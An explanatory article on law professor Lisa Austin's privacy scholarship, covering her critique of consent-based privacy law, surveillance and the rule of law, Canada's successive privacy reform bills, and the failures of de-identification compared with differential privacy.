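# Lisa Austin on privacy, data governance and the legal regulation of AI

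## Lisa Austin's work and the Canadian law it addresses

Lisa Austin is a professor of law at the University of Toronto who writes on privacy, property and legal theory. Her privacy work covers data protection law, which governs how organizations may handle information about people, and increasingly the wider question of who should get access to data and on what terms. She has written much of her recent privacy work with David Lie, a computer engineer at the same university. The main statute her work addresses is Canada's federal privacy law for business, which successive governments have been trying to replace since 2020.

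### Career and posts

Austin trained in law and philosophy. She earned her first degree at McMaster University in 1994 and her graduate degrees at the University of Toronto, finishing with a doctorate in philosophy in 2005. She joined the Ontario bar the following year. Before her faculty appointment, she clerked for Justice Frank Iacobucci of the Supreme Court of Canada. According to her University of Toronto law faculty profile, *Lisa Austin*, Canadian courts including the Supreme Court have cited her privacy work. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute for the study of the internet and society, lists her as Professor and Chair in Law and Technology.

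Austin co-founded the IT3 Lab, a three-year project at the University of Toronto in which lawyers and engineers worked on making digital technologies more transparent and accountable. The university's engineering faculty lists her as a cross-appointed professor, an unusual post for a property theorist.

Austin has been an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, a research institute at the same university, but it is unclear whether she still is. The institute's *Lisa Austin* named her an associate director in November 2024. In January 2026 the Berkman Klein Center's page described her as having "recently served" in that post, but in March 2026 the law faculty's profile still listed her in it. The Berkman Klein page and the faculty profile are both undated, and university profiles can go years without an update, so the later listing does not settle the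 question.

The list of her writings, the University of Toronto's *Works Published*, shows how early the main themes appear. In 2006 she published two articles on the federal privacy statute, one of them under the title *Is Consent the Foundation of Fair Information Practices?* Three years later she and Trudo Lemmens wrote on biobanks, which store human tissue and the health data that go with it, and their title announced the end of individual control over health information. A chapter of 2014 has its thesis in its subtitle, *Why Privacy is About Power, Not Consent (or Harm)*. The collaboration with Lie followed, with articles on data sharing in 2019, on data trusts in 2021 and on privacy policies in 2022. (A data trust is a body that decides on access to data for the benefit of others, though people use the term for several different arrangements.)

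Austin has also written about property and the rule of law. She and Dennis Klimchuk edited a volume on whether the rule of law, usually a doctrine about the state, also applies to dealings between private parties. That question matters for privacy because the organizations that hold the most data about people are often companies.

Austin and Frédéric Pelletier wrote a model policy on public access to court records, an area where open justice and the privacy of litigants conflict. The Canadian Judicial Council approved it in 2005, and the Supreme Court based its own policy on it in 2009. In 2016 Austin testified twice before the House of Commons committee on privacy and ethics, once on the privacy statute that governs federal departments and once on information sharing for national security. That year she also made submissions to the federal Privacy Commissioner on the consent model in private-sector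 privacy law.

The Berkman Klein Center describes her current research as aimed at "moving past privacy law" towards a broader idea of data governance.

### Fair information practices and PIPEDA

Most data protection laws are based on fair information practices, a set of principles that took shape in the 1970s, when governments and large companies began to keep records on computers. The principles have changed little since. They hold that an organization should say why it wants information about a person, get the person's consent, collect no more than the purpose needs, and use the information only for that purpose. It should also keep the information accurate and secure, be open about its practices, and let people see and correct what it holds about them. Organizations may keep records about people as long as they follow this procedure.

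Canada wrote these principles into federal law through the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA, which has applied to businesses since 2001. Unusually, the drafters attached an existing industry standard, the Canadian Standards Association's Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information, and told organizations to follow it, instead of turning the principles into ordinary statutory rules. *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026), a Canadian privacy lawyer's commentary on privacylawyer.ca, notes that this instruction is subject to exceptions.

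The third of the Code's ten principles sets the default that Austin's work disputes. An organization needs the individual's "knowledge and consent" to collect, use or disclose personal information, except where that would be inappropriate. The Act lists the exceptions. Consent can be express, as when a customer ticks a box, or implied from what the customer does. Which form is enough depends on how sensitive the information is and what the person would reasonably expect.

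Even when an individual has consented, PIPEDA limits organizations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. On 23 November 2026 the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, relied on this rule before a parliamentary committee that was studying the use of AI to set prices. He was discussing personalized pricing, in which a seller tailors the price to what it knows about the buyer. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026), Dufresne said the requirements include an appropriate purpose, meaningful consent and openness about use. He also announced a consultation, with guidance to follow in the new year. Canada has no general AI statute, so much of the regulation of a practice like this one falls to privacy law.

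Enforcement is mild. The Commissioner acts mainly as an ombudsman, investigating complaints, publishing findings and encouraging organizations to comply, and can name offenders publicly. A case has to go to the Federal Court for a binding order or damages. The court hears it afresh, and the complainant must prove both the breach and the harm.

### An online order

Suppose a customer in Halifax orders a winter coat online for delivery to her home. PIPEDA divides what happens to her information into collection, use and disclosure.

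The shop *collects* information when she types in her name, address, email and card number, and when its website records, perhaps without her knowledge, what device she is using and which other coats she looked at. It *uses* the information when it charges her card, prints the label and keeps a record in case she returns the coat. It also uses the information, for different purposes, if it later draws on that record to suggest boots or decide what price to show her. It *discloses* information when it gives her name and address to an independent courier company, or her purchase history to an advertising firm.

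By ordering a coat, she implies that the courier may have her address, since the shop cannot ship the coat without it. To show that she also agreed to share information with the advertising firm, the shop will usually point to a privacy policy that she accepted with a click and probably did not read. Legally the two cases have the same structure, because in each the shop names a purpose and the customer agrees to it. But the order is much stronger evidence of what she wanted than the click on the policy, and much of the dispute over consent is about how much weight the law should give that click.

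Collection, use and disclosure each need their own justification, so collecting data can break the law even if the data is never used or disclosed. The federal Commissioner and three provincial counterparts applied this principle in 2022 to the mobile app of Tim Hortons, a chain of coffee shops. The app had about 1.6 million active users in July 2020, and the regulators found that the way it collected their location broke privacy law. A commentary on privacylawyer.ca says the company never used the location data and calls the affair a case of "no harm, no foul". But under a law built on fair information practices, collecting the data without a proper basis is itself a breach. Class actions followed and were settled for gift cards worth about 16 million dollars in total.

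### Personal information as the trigger

These duties apply only when the shop is handling personal information, which PIPEDA defines as information about an identifiable individual. The Act also covers only commercial activity and the employees of federally regulated businesses, so a neighbour who notes down what the courier brings has no duties under it. Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have their own private-sector statutes. In disputes over data analysis and AI, the definition of personal information is usually the condition that matters, because an organization can change its data so that the data fall outside it.

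Suppose the shop makes a second table of its orders, deleting the names, street addresses and card numbers but keeping the postal code, date, item and price. A market research company offers to buy the table. If the rows are still information about identifiable individuals, the rules described above all apply, so the shop needs a basis for the disclosure, has to protect the table, and answers to the Commissioner. If they are not, PIPEDA does not apply to the table, and the shop may sell it to anyone, for any purpose, without telling its customers.

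So a great deal depends on a single classification, which is hard to make. A Canadian postal code can cover one apartment building. Somebody who knows that a neighbour had a coat delivered on a certain Tuesday may be able to pick out her row and see what she paid. If the table also includes a customer number linking her orders over a year, which a market researcher would want, anyone who recognizes one purchase can find all the others. Whether the table identifies her depends on what else its reader knows, and the shop can't tell that from the table. The shop also makes the first judgement itself, and it has a financial incentive to decide that the table doesn't identify anyone, because it could then sell the data.

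De-identification means removing or altering details so that a dataset no longer points to particular people. PIPEDA has no separate rules for it, but the reform bills do. They would also widen what counts as personal information. For example, a shop might guess from a customer's orders that she is pregnant, which she never told it. Akinremi and Harding (2026) point out in *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* that the latest bill would expressly count such inferred information as personal.

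### Three bills in six years

The federal government has tried three times to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. Bill C-11, introduced on 17 November 2020, would have enacted a Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) and set up an accompanying tribunal. The House of Commons debated it that month at second reading, the stage at which members consider a bill's general principle, and was still debating it on 26 March 2021 (openparliament.ca, 2021). The bill "died on the Order Paper" when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021, because unfinished bills lapse when a session ends.

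Bill C-27 followed on 16 June 2022. It brought back the CPPA and the tribunal and added a third part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have regulated AI systems. The bill was being studied in committee when prorogation ended the session on 6 January 2025, and it lapsed. Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) gives both dates. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the bill's failure delayed privacy reform a second time and left Canada without a broad federal law on AI.

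Evan Solomon, the federal minister responsible for AI, introduced the third bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026. It would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act under a new regulator, and it leaves out the AI statute. The bill keeps the principles of PIPEDA but writes them out as ordinary legislation. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) calls the scheme "still consent-based".

C-36 has not become law. On 25 August 2026, the official record of the Parliament of Canada (2026) listed it at second reading in the House of Commons, with no debate yet held. Members were due back from the summer recess on 21 September, and by late October Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, counted privacy reform among the digital bills under debate. Didomi's *Bill C-36* (2026), a notice for a seminar on 9 December, describes the bill as "still moving through Parliament". Didomi sells consent management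 software, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Commissioner treating PIPEDA as the governing law in late November. Gowling WLG warns that even if the bill passes, its duties may take years to come into effect. PIPEDA, which Austin examined in 2006, is therefore still in force, and the bill that would replace it keeps the feature she questioned.

### Austin's three claims

Austin argues that consent cannot be the basis of privacy law, because privacy is fundamentally about the power others hold over people, and one person's consent does little to limit that power.

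Austin and her co-authors argue that removing identifiers from data has failed as a safeguard, and that the law should therefore not exempt a dataset from regulation just because names have been removed.

Austin and Lie propose that organizations share data only under technical controls that a regulator can inspect, for instance in a facility where one organization runs computations on another's data without seeing the raw records.

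## Consent, power and the rule of law

In her 2014 chapter on privacy and power, *Enough About Me*, Austin argues that a law based on consent would fail even people who read everything they agreed to. Her objection is more basic than the one critics of consent often start with, which is that hardly anyone reads privacy policies.

### How consent law falls back on an idea of privacy

Austin begins her argument with an apparent advantage of consent, that legislators don't have to define what is private. People disagree about that, and the answer changes with the setting. Statutes like PIPEDA cover personal information whether or not anyone would call it private, and each person decides what to share. Austin considers this a real advantage because older ideas of privacy focus on the harm of revealing intimate facts and fit modern data collection badly.

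Her next premise is that nobody can apply such a law without bringing an idea of privacy back in. *World Without Privacy 4*, a set of blog notes on a talk Austin gave about the chapter, gives two reasons. First, police and businesses also have claims on information, and the individual's own preference can't settle how to weigh those claims against the individual's. Second, a business can't find out how each customer feels about each fact, so PIPEDA ties the form of consent to the information's sensitivity and the individual's reasonable expectations. But ranking information by sensitivity means deciding what is private, which the law was supposed to leave to the individual.

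The idea regulators fall back on therefore misses much of what companies now do. Austin's main example is a 2009 ruling on Facebook by the federal Privacy Commissioner, which she revisits in *Re-reading Westin* (2019). The Commissioner held that Facebook's default settings had to match its users' reasonable expectations. Because people join Facebook to share things, the Commissioner accepted defaults that showed their information to friends and networks, but objected to showing photos to everyone. Austin replies that Facebook had helped to create those expectations. A company that succeeds in designing its site to encourage disclosure lowers the legal standard it has to meet.

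The same ruling let Facebook require users to accept advertising, because advertising paid for the site. In the talk, Austin said she had read several years of the Commissioner's findings on consent and that business interest had basically decided every case. If she read them correctly, the regulator accepted a purpose as reasonable for the business and then treated consent as implied, so whether users had actually agreed did not affect the outcome.

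Consent also weakened people's constitutional protection against the state. Several lower courts had let police obtain internet subscribers' details from their providers without a warrant, partly because the subscribers' contracts, which hardly anyone had read, said that the company might share such information. In June 2014, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *R v. Spencer* that police need a warrant even when the provider is willing to help. Austin wanted that result, but the Court reached it by treating anonymity as a part of privacy, which fits awkwardly with her claim in the talk that the concept of privacy had lost its analytic rigour.

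### Power and harm

Austin uses "power" in two senses, both taken from the law of trespass, where much of privacy law began. The first is the power to do something. Property law compensates people for injuries, but it also lets them do things that would be impossible without legal rules, such as leaving a house to a friend by will. Austin argues that we should also consider what privacy law enables people to do. The second is power over people. Early English and American search cases were trespass suits, and Austin reads the judges as worried about arbitrary official action as well as private property. On this view, the law should address who is exercising power and how to hold them accountable.

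Neither question requires proof of harm. Someone who walks across a field without permission has trespassed even if the grass is undamaged. Austin thinks looking for harm puts privacy at a disadvantage, because the harms are diffuse and the competing interests, such as catching a criminal, are pressing. When judges can't find a specific injury, they tend to discount the claim.

Some people still defend harm as a basis for privacy law. Ignacio Cofone's book *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023) also criticizes consent, but its subtitle, *Harm and Power in the Information Economy*, puts harm beside power. A law based on harm is practical because courts are used to asking what injury a person suffered and who should pay for it. Austin had argued before Cofone's book came out that the law can act before anyone is harmed. A driver who speeds on an empty road wrongs nobody, yet the state enforces speed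 limits because speeding is risky, and Austin would regulate risky information practices in the same way. But the analogy partly supports the harm-based view, since speed limits exist because crashes injure people, even if no one has to prove harm in a given case.

A harder objection is that judges would have little to apply if the law focused on "power". Tanya Cooper, a law professor who moderated the talk, described child welfare courts in which poor families can't refuse to hand over information and closed hearings hide how officials treat them. Cooper liked the shift from consent to power but asked how to put it into practice. According to *World Without Privacy 4*, Austin suggested training judges to leave unnecessary details, such as a house address, out of their judgments. That would protect some of the families' privacy but do little to limit the power Cooper described.

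Austin came closer to a test in *Digital Power and Law's Rule* (2024), her commentary on a book by the legal philosopher Gerald Postema. Postema is concerned with the power to influence people who depend heavily on whoever holds it. He calls such power arbitrary when its holder considers only its own perspective and answers to nobody, a definition that a court could apply. Austin accepts most of this account but objects that Postema focuses on those who hold power and neglects the structures that give it to them. Her own suggestions, such as requiring legal authority for flows of data and creating new bodies to govern them, would mostly have to be carried out by a legislature.

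### Privacy as something to choose

Austin Sarat, who edited the book in which the chapter appeared, offered another reply at the talk. He said that if implied consent is the problem, a believer in consent would simply abolish it. Lisa Austin answered that if privacy is just control over one's information, a person who freely tells everyone everything has lost no privacy, although most people would say she had given it up. That person must have given up something other than the choice itself, and lawmakers need to identify it to protect privacy.

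Austin finds an answer in Alan Westin, the American scholar whose *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) is the usual source for the idea that privacy means control. Westin defined privacy as a claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about oneself, but he also described four states that a person may want to withdraw into: solitude, intimacy within a small group, anonymity in public, and reserve, which means holding something back while others tactfully allow it. On Austin's reading, a person who chooses privacy over disclosure is choosing one of these states, and she can do so only if it is available. For example, she needs a door she can close to have solitude, or a shop that accepts cash to buy things anonymously.

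Austin wants the law to secure "meaningful choice". She compares consent reform to improving the nutrition labels in a neighbourhood whose shops sell no fresh fruit or vegetables. The residents do choose what they eat, and better labels would help them choose among the foods on sale, but they still couldn't buy fresh produce there.

This changes what the law might require of a seller. Someone who pays cash in a shop doesn't have to say who she is. Online, she has to give payment and delivery details, and data protection law is usually read as requiring only that the seller ask for no more than it needs. Austin would sometimes make the seller show that it needs to identify the customer at all. Austin doesn't think people should be able to buy everything anonymously, because much depends on their other options. If a city's buses accept only payments that identify the passenger, people who can't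 afford cars lose the chance to travel anonymously while drivers keep it.

Austin takes her standard from Canadian human rights law, which requires organizations to accommodate disabilities up to the point of "undue hardship". Businesses would have to offer privacy-protecting options up to the same point. Sarat doubted that the public would support duties like these. Austin replied that Canadians now find it unthinkable to put up a new building without wheelchair access, and proposed "a building code for privacy".

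Defenders of control object that consent protects autonomy. *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, a reply to Cofone, grants that consent has failed in several ways but argues that people need to feel in control of their information to develop a self and deal with others. *In Defense of Privacy-As-Control (Properly Understood)* (Birnhack 2023) also defends control against a growing number of critics, most of them American. Much of this is compatible with Austin's view. She leaves the choice with the individual and opposes banning certain uses of sensitive information even when the person agrees to them, because a ban would force privacy on people. She also cites Birnhack's warning against confusing control with consent. The feeling of control is weaker support for consent law than it looks, since someone who has just clicked "I agree" may feel in control of information that the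 company can send almost anywhere.

Austin finds privacy an awkward label for some worries about data. Westin discussed employers who used personality tests to choose staff, and Austin thinks his real complaint was that nobody could see or dispute how they reached their decisions. She finds the label even more awkward for the unfairness of decisions made by algorithms, and suggests that these may need a broader account of data governance.

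### Surveillance that is lawful on paper

The state obtains much of its information from the companies that collect it. In *Technological Tattletales and Constitutional Black Holes* (2015), Austin argues that this adds to state power and calls for new constitutional limits. In the same year she published two papers on surveillance and the rule of law, the principle that the state must itself obey the law. One of them, *Lawful Illegality*, responds to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American and allied intelligence agencies. Many people thought the surveillance he revealed must be illegal, while the agencies said it was all lawful. Austin assumes the agencies were sincere, and argues that the problem is that secrecy, complexity and national borders let surveillance satisfy the law without being constrained by it.

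Secrecy lets an agency decide the limits of its own powers. Canada's electronic intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), relied on unpublished legal opinions and pointed to an independent commissioner who reviewed its work. But when the commissioner and the government disagreed about the law, the government's view prevailed. In his report for 2005–2006, Commissioner Lamer said he had assessed CSE's activities using the Justice Department's interpretation, although his own counsel disagreed with the department about key provisions. His review could therefore show only that CSE had followed the government's reading of the law. The risk of a lawsuit usually gives lawyers a reason to be careful with permissive advice, but people can't sue over surveillance they don't know about.

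Complexity makes even public legislation hard to understand. Bill C-30 (2012) would have let police and the security service, CSIS, demand subscriber details without a warrant. The government defended it as a way to fight crimes such as child pornography. But the signals intelligence agency, CSE, could give the police and CSIS technical help, and by May 2012 the government knew that such data could help to track people in real time. Austin calls it "perfectly conceivable" that the government knew the bill would make such tracking possible. The government never raised the possibility in public, and it shelved the bill in 2013 after protests.

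Intelligence agencies can use gaps in legal protection between countries. A Canadian's Gmail messages are stored on American servers. When Austin wrote, American law let officials target foreigners abroad once a court had approved broad categories of intelligence for the year, and most of the safeguards protected only Americans. A Federal Court decision also revealed the Canadian government's view that CSIS and CSE could ask a foreign agency to intercept Canadians' communications in ways that would require a warrant in Canada. Each country could say it was obeying its own law. It was uncertain whether Canadian agencies used this power to the full, and Austin has stronger evidence of the government's view of its powers than of how it used them.

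Austin's remedies follow from the assumption that agencies act in good faith. An agency that already believes it is obeying the law won't change much if told to obey it. It needs an outside body, such as a court, that can reject its interpretation of the law, and probably an international treaty with its own oversight.

Austin later used *Spencer* to argue that a warrant makes up for the loss of an informal check on police. When police ask around a neighbourhood about a suspect, many people see what they are doing, and each can decide whether to trust them. That check is lost when police ask a phone company, because one firm decides and nobody else knows. In her view, a warrant can serve this purpose even if the information is no more private than what neighbours might share.

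She makes the same point about automation. A bank acts through its employees, who can adapt a rule to local circumstances, refuse to carry it out or tell a journalist about it. An automated system removes many of these people and much of the restraint they provided. Austin still thinks AI could help check whether organizations comply with the law, provided the law controls its use, just as it controls the police.

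### The test of Bill C-11

Austin applied these ideas clause by clause to Bill C-11, the 2020 reform bill. In *Who decides?*, a commentary for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, she considers a customer who wants home delivery but doesn't want to give the shop her address. The bill let a business insist on consent to whatever was necessary to provide the product, so the shop could refuse the order.

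Austin thinks that consent adds nothing here. The customer is free not to buy the coat, but once she asks the shop to deliver it, she can't sensibly withhold her address. The shop can't demand whatever it likes either, because regulators and courts decide what counts as necessary. If it also wanted to send her purchase history to an advertising firm, a test based on whether she clicked "I agree" would allow that as well as the use of her address. A necessity test would allow only the use of her address, however many boxes she ticked. The necessity rule protects her, and it would do so just as well if the law stopped calling her order a form of consent.

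The strength of the necessity rule depends on how the purpose is defined. In the Facebook case, the regulator treated advertising as part of the service, and on that view almost any data that helps to sell advertisements can look necessary. Austin therefore also relies on proportionality, which means asking whether the purpose is legitimate, how sensitive the information is and whether the benefit justifies the loss of privacy. Courts already apply necessity and proportionality in constitutional and human rights cases. This partly answers Cooper, because a judge can apply them without defining power.

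Section 18 of the bill listed "business activities" for which an organization could collect or use information without the person's knowledge or consent. The exception applied only if a reasonable person would expect the collection or use and its purpose was not to influence the individual. Austin supports exceptions of this kind. She thinks it more honest to list them than to pretend that people have agreed by implication, and she notes that consent is one of six lawful grounds for using data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. But she would drop the exception to knowledge, so that people could still find out what organizations were doing, and abolish implied consent in the rest of the bill.

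Austin accepts the exception for activities necessary to deliver what the customer ordered. She also accepts the exceptions for security and safety, because one customer's refusal could put others at risk.

She would delete the exception for organizations that can't practicably ask for consent because they have no direct relationship with the individual. These include data brokers and much of the advertising trade. The people concerned have made no deal with these companies, and no legislature or court has approved what the companies do. Austin would also delete the exception for reducing "commercial risk", or replace it with something like the GDPR's ground for legal obligations. Almost any commercial interest can count as a risk, so the clause would let companies decide for themselves when to skip consent, whereas a legal obligation is a public decision. Her theory of power does give usable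 results here, because she asks whether each exception rests on a voluntary transaction or a public decision.

Austin doubts that section 18's general conditions would prevent abuse, though the government might have answered that they would. People can come to expect bad behaviour, so "reasonable expectations" may protect very little, and a company could profile one group to influence another.

The bill's large new penalties did not apply to breaches of section 18 or section 12, which required appropriate purposes for collecting, using and disclosing information. Section 12 made less intrusive alternatives merely a factor to consider, and only if they offered comparable benefits at a comparable cost. The penalties did apply to section 13, but that section limited only what an organization collected. A shop could therefore face a heavy penalty for collecting more information than it needed,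 but none under section 12 or 13 for using or disclosing properly collected information more widely than necessary.

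## De-identified data in Canada's privacy bills and the proposed AI act

A necessity test protects a customer only while the law treats the data as information about her. The shop in Halifax could delete the names from its orders and argue that most of the rules no longer apply. Bills C-11 and C-27 both set out what the shop could then do with the remaining data. Austin and three computing researchers at the University of Toronto, David Lie, Aleksandar Nikolov and Nicolas Papernot, think C-27's rules for this data were bad. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *We need a 21st century framework for 21st century problems*, they call de-identification "a failed paradigm".

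### Why removing identifiers fails

Organizations usually de-identify data by deleting direct identifiers, such as names, and blurring quasi-identifiers, such as postal codes, which can identify a person when combined with other facts. The four authors argue that nobody can be certain which details belong in either category, because that depends on what other people know now or will find out later.

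Their example comes from the Australian state of Victoria, which in 2018 released a large set of public transit records after replacing each traveller's card number with a random one. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, Papernot told the parliamentary committee studying Bill C-27 that researchers found their own trips in the data by looking for the times and places where they had tapped on and off. They then worked out their colleagues' random numbers, which let them look up every other trip the colleagues had made, including visits to the doctor. Papernot added that AI can automate this kind of search, so that it works on a large share of the people in a dataset.

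Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro defended de-identification in 2014, arguing that it works when done properly and that critics had made too much of attacks on badly prepared data. Victoria's release was badly prepared in this sense, because the random numbers still linked each traveller's whole history.

A more careful method is *k*-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a table to appear in at least *k* rows. Suppose the shop wants to release four orders with *k* = 2, and treats postal codes and delivery dates as the quasi-identifiers. It shortens each postal code to three characters and replaces each date with the week it falls in.

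| Original postal code and date | Released postal code and date | Item |
|---|---|---|
| B3H 2K5, 4 November | B3H, 1–7 November | Maternity coat |
| B3H 4R2, 6 November | B3H, 1–7 November | Maternity coat |
| B3K 1T9, 12 November | B3K, 8–14 November | Rain boots |
| B3K 5M3, 13 November | B3K, 8–14 November | Ski jacket |

A neighbour who saw a parcel arrive on 4 November can't tell which of the two B3H rows is the customer's. But both rows list a maternity coat, so the neighbour still learns what she bought. In the other pair, someone who knows that the customer doesn't ski can guess that she bought the boots. The shop could use larger groups or require varied items in each, but it would still have to guess what the neighbours know. Travel histories are even harder to protect this way, because hardly any two people make all the same trips.

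The shop has also made its data less useful, because an analyst can no longer tell whether orders rose after a snowfall on 5 November. The four authors raise this problem for machine learning in particular, since the details an organization removes may be the ones needed to train a model. They think de-identifying health records before training a model on them would fail to protect the patients and could also prevent a useful medical application.

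### Differential privacy

The four authors prefer techniques that control the analysis. One is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted. Another is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a result.

Let *M* be an analysis that includes some randomness. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

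$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy loss parameter. When it is zero, the data have no effect on how likely each result is, so privacy is perfect but the results are useless. Larger values allow more accurate answers but give less protection.

Suppose a market research company asks the shop how many customers in B3H bought a maternity coat. The true answer is 40, but it would be 39 if one particular customer hadn't bought one. Since one person can change the count by at most 1, the shop can meet the definition by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2. A published answer of 41 then has a probability density of about 0.152 if she bought the coat and 0.092 if she didn't. The ratio is about 1.65, or *e* to the power 0.5, which is the most the definition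 allows. Even a reader who knew everyone else's orders, and initially thought she was equally likely to have bought a coat or not, could become at most about 62% sure that she had.

The noisy count is within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. An error of that size matters with 40 customers but is negligible with 40,000. But privacy losses add up. Ten such answers have a combined ε of 5, which allows a ratio of about 148, so the shop has to limit how many questions it answers.

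Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with a published answer. The four authors conclude that a law compatible with differential privacy might not need a ban on re-identification. That reasoning applies to the published count, but the shop must still protect the original orders it holds. The authors also value the method because it measures risk without guesses about what outsiders know. Somebody still has to choose ε, though, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much privacy loss a legislature should accept.

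Papernot told the committee that differential privacy would have protected the colleagues in the Victoria case. This is right if the limit covers all of a traveller's trips together. The state would have had to publish noisy statistics or artificial records instead of the real records, and some researchers would have found those less useful.

### Two definitions of "de-identify"

The federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners applied the existing test for personal information to Cadillac Fairview, a shopping mall company that had tracked shoppers by their phones' unique codes. They found that the codes were not personal information in the circumstances, so the company could collect them without consent. They reached the opposite conclusion about the company's video analytics.

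Bill C-11 would have kept de-identified information under the law while letting organizations use or disclose it without consent for certain purposes. In *Bill C-11 and exceptions to consent for de-identified personal information*, Austin and Lie saw advantages in this approach. They think re-identification risk is a matter of degree, with no clear line between identifiable and unidentifiable data. They also worry about what companies do with de-identified data, such as building profiles, even if nobody is re-identified.

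But C-11's test for de-identified data was almost the same as the test the commissioners had used to decide that Cadillac Fairview's phone codes weren't personal information. A company that collected unidentifiable codes might therefore have had no duties, while a company that collected names and then removed them would have stayed regulated, even if the risk was the same.

Bill C-27 changed the definition.

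| Element | Bill C-11 (2020) | Bill C-27 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| What the organization does | "modify personal information" or "create information from personal information" | "modify personal information" |
| Means | "using technical processes" | None specified |
| Standard | The information "does not identify an individual" or could not do so "in reasonably foreseeable circumstances" | An individual "cannot be directly identified from it" |
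| Other data | "alone or in combination with other information" | Not mentioned |
| Remaining risk | Not mentioned | "a risk of the individual being identified remains" |

Because of the word "directly", the shop's table would count as de-identified under C-27 once the names and card numbers were removed, even if any neighbour could pick out the customer's row. The four authors call this a very weak definition.

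C-27's drafters had a partial answer, because they had split the old category in two and set a stricter standard for "anonymized" information. Only information that met this standard fell outside the law. As Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) shows, the bill treated de-identified data as personal information except under a list of sections. But that list included section 21, on internal research, and section 39, on disclosure for "socially beneficial purposes". The weak definition mattered most under these sections, because they let an organization use or disclose de-identified data without the individual's consent.

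The drafters relied on two provisions to control the remaining risk. One, section 75, banned re-identification only by organizations, so it didn't cover a rogue employee or a stranger who got hold of the data after a breach. Organizations risked a fine for knowingly breaking the ban, but faced no serious penalty for re-identifying people through negligence. Austin and Lie had found the same gap in C-11. They noted that the bill gave organizations a "due diligence" defence against penalties, so those that took proper care would have avoided a penalty for negligence.

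Section 74 required protective measures in proportion to the sensitivity of the information and the purpose of de-identifying it. The four authors argue that this duty had the same weakness as the definition. The purpose was to prevent direct identification, so a shop that had deleted the names could argue that it had done enough. The authors put this point as a question, and a regulator might well have disagreed, since the sensitivity of the data would hardly matter if deleting names were always enough.

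Finally, the authors object that C-27 made the legal status of better techniques uncertain. The noisy count protects the customer without altering the shop's table, but the bill defined de-identification as modifying personal information. C-27 dropped C-11's phrase about creating information from personal information, which would have fitted the count better.

I would be wrong to call this a serious obstacle, however, if the shop can delete the names first and then run the count.

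De-identifying data takes very little effort under such a weak definition. The more likely problem, which the paper also raises, is that companies will see better methods as unnecessary because deleting names already satisfies the law.

### The advantage of already having data

Austin and Lie found another problem in C-11, which restricted the disclosure of de-identified data more than its use. A company could use its own de-identified data for internal research and development without its customers' consent. This would have greatly benefited Google and Facebook, which already hold vast amounts of data. A small firm that needed another organization's data would have gained much less, because that organization would have had to disclose it. Outside business deals such as mergers, C-11 allowed such disclosure only for socially beneficial purposes, such as health or the environment, and only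 to recipients such as governments, universities and hospitals.

Austin and Lie suggested widening the exception for socially beneficial purposes. They also wanted section 12, on appropriate purposes, to take account of harms beyond individual privacy. When the exception returned in C-27, witnesses disagreed about it. François Joli-Coeur supported it and said that others on his panel wanted to let private organizations receive data too (openparliament.ca). Yuka Sai objected that the government could declare any purpose or public body "socially beneficial" without consumers knowing, and recalled that the telecom company Telus had given cellphone data to the federal public health agency (openparliament.ca). Widening the exception would reduce large companies' advantage but would also send data to more places, so it fits Austin and Lie's other views only if the recipients work under strong technical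 controls.

### Functionally non-identifying information

The four authors would drop the word "de-identify" and regulate "functionally non-identifying information". This is information about persons that an organization manages so that identifying someone is not reasonably foreseeable and its processing doesn't make identification significantly more likely. The organization may modify the data, create new information from it, use privacy-protective analysis, control access through a trusted computing environment, or combine these methods.

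The shop would probably meet this definition if it kept its orders on a secure system and gave the market researcher only noisy counts, but probably not if it emailed the researcher a table without names. The definition still requires a judgement about what is "reasonably foreseeable", a kind of prediction the authors distrust. But the shop would have more control over the answer, because it would decide who sees the data and what they can do with them.

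An earlier version of the proposal, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why we should regulate information about persons, not “personal information”*, would also make mistakes about identifiability less serious. The law would cover all information about persons, including groups, and identifiability would affect only particular duties, such as whether an organization needs consent. A shop that misjudged whether its table was identifiable would get some of its duties wrong but would still be subject to the law.

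The authors pair their definition with a duty to keep privacy risks proportionate to the purpose and the sensitivity of the information. In their C-27 commentary, the definition includes the privacy risk of learning something about a specific individual "that could not be learned without their data", which is close to differential privacy. But the proposed proportionality clause omits that condition and refers to any risk of learning information about a specific individual.

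Suppose a lender studies thousands of loans and concludes that people in one neighbourhood often default. Removing any one borrower's data would leave the conclusion unchanged, so under the narrower wording there is no privacy risk. If the lender uses the pattern to judge a particular applicant, it has inferred something about her, and the broader wording applies. But if it stops advertising loans in the neighbourhood, it has learned nothing about any specific person, and neither wording clearly covers the harm.

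The broader wording also has a drawback. From a medical study that links smoking to cancer, a doctor can learn something about every patient who smokes, including those who weren't in the study. Researchers would have to treat that useful finding as a privacy risk and show that it was proportionate.

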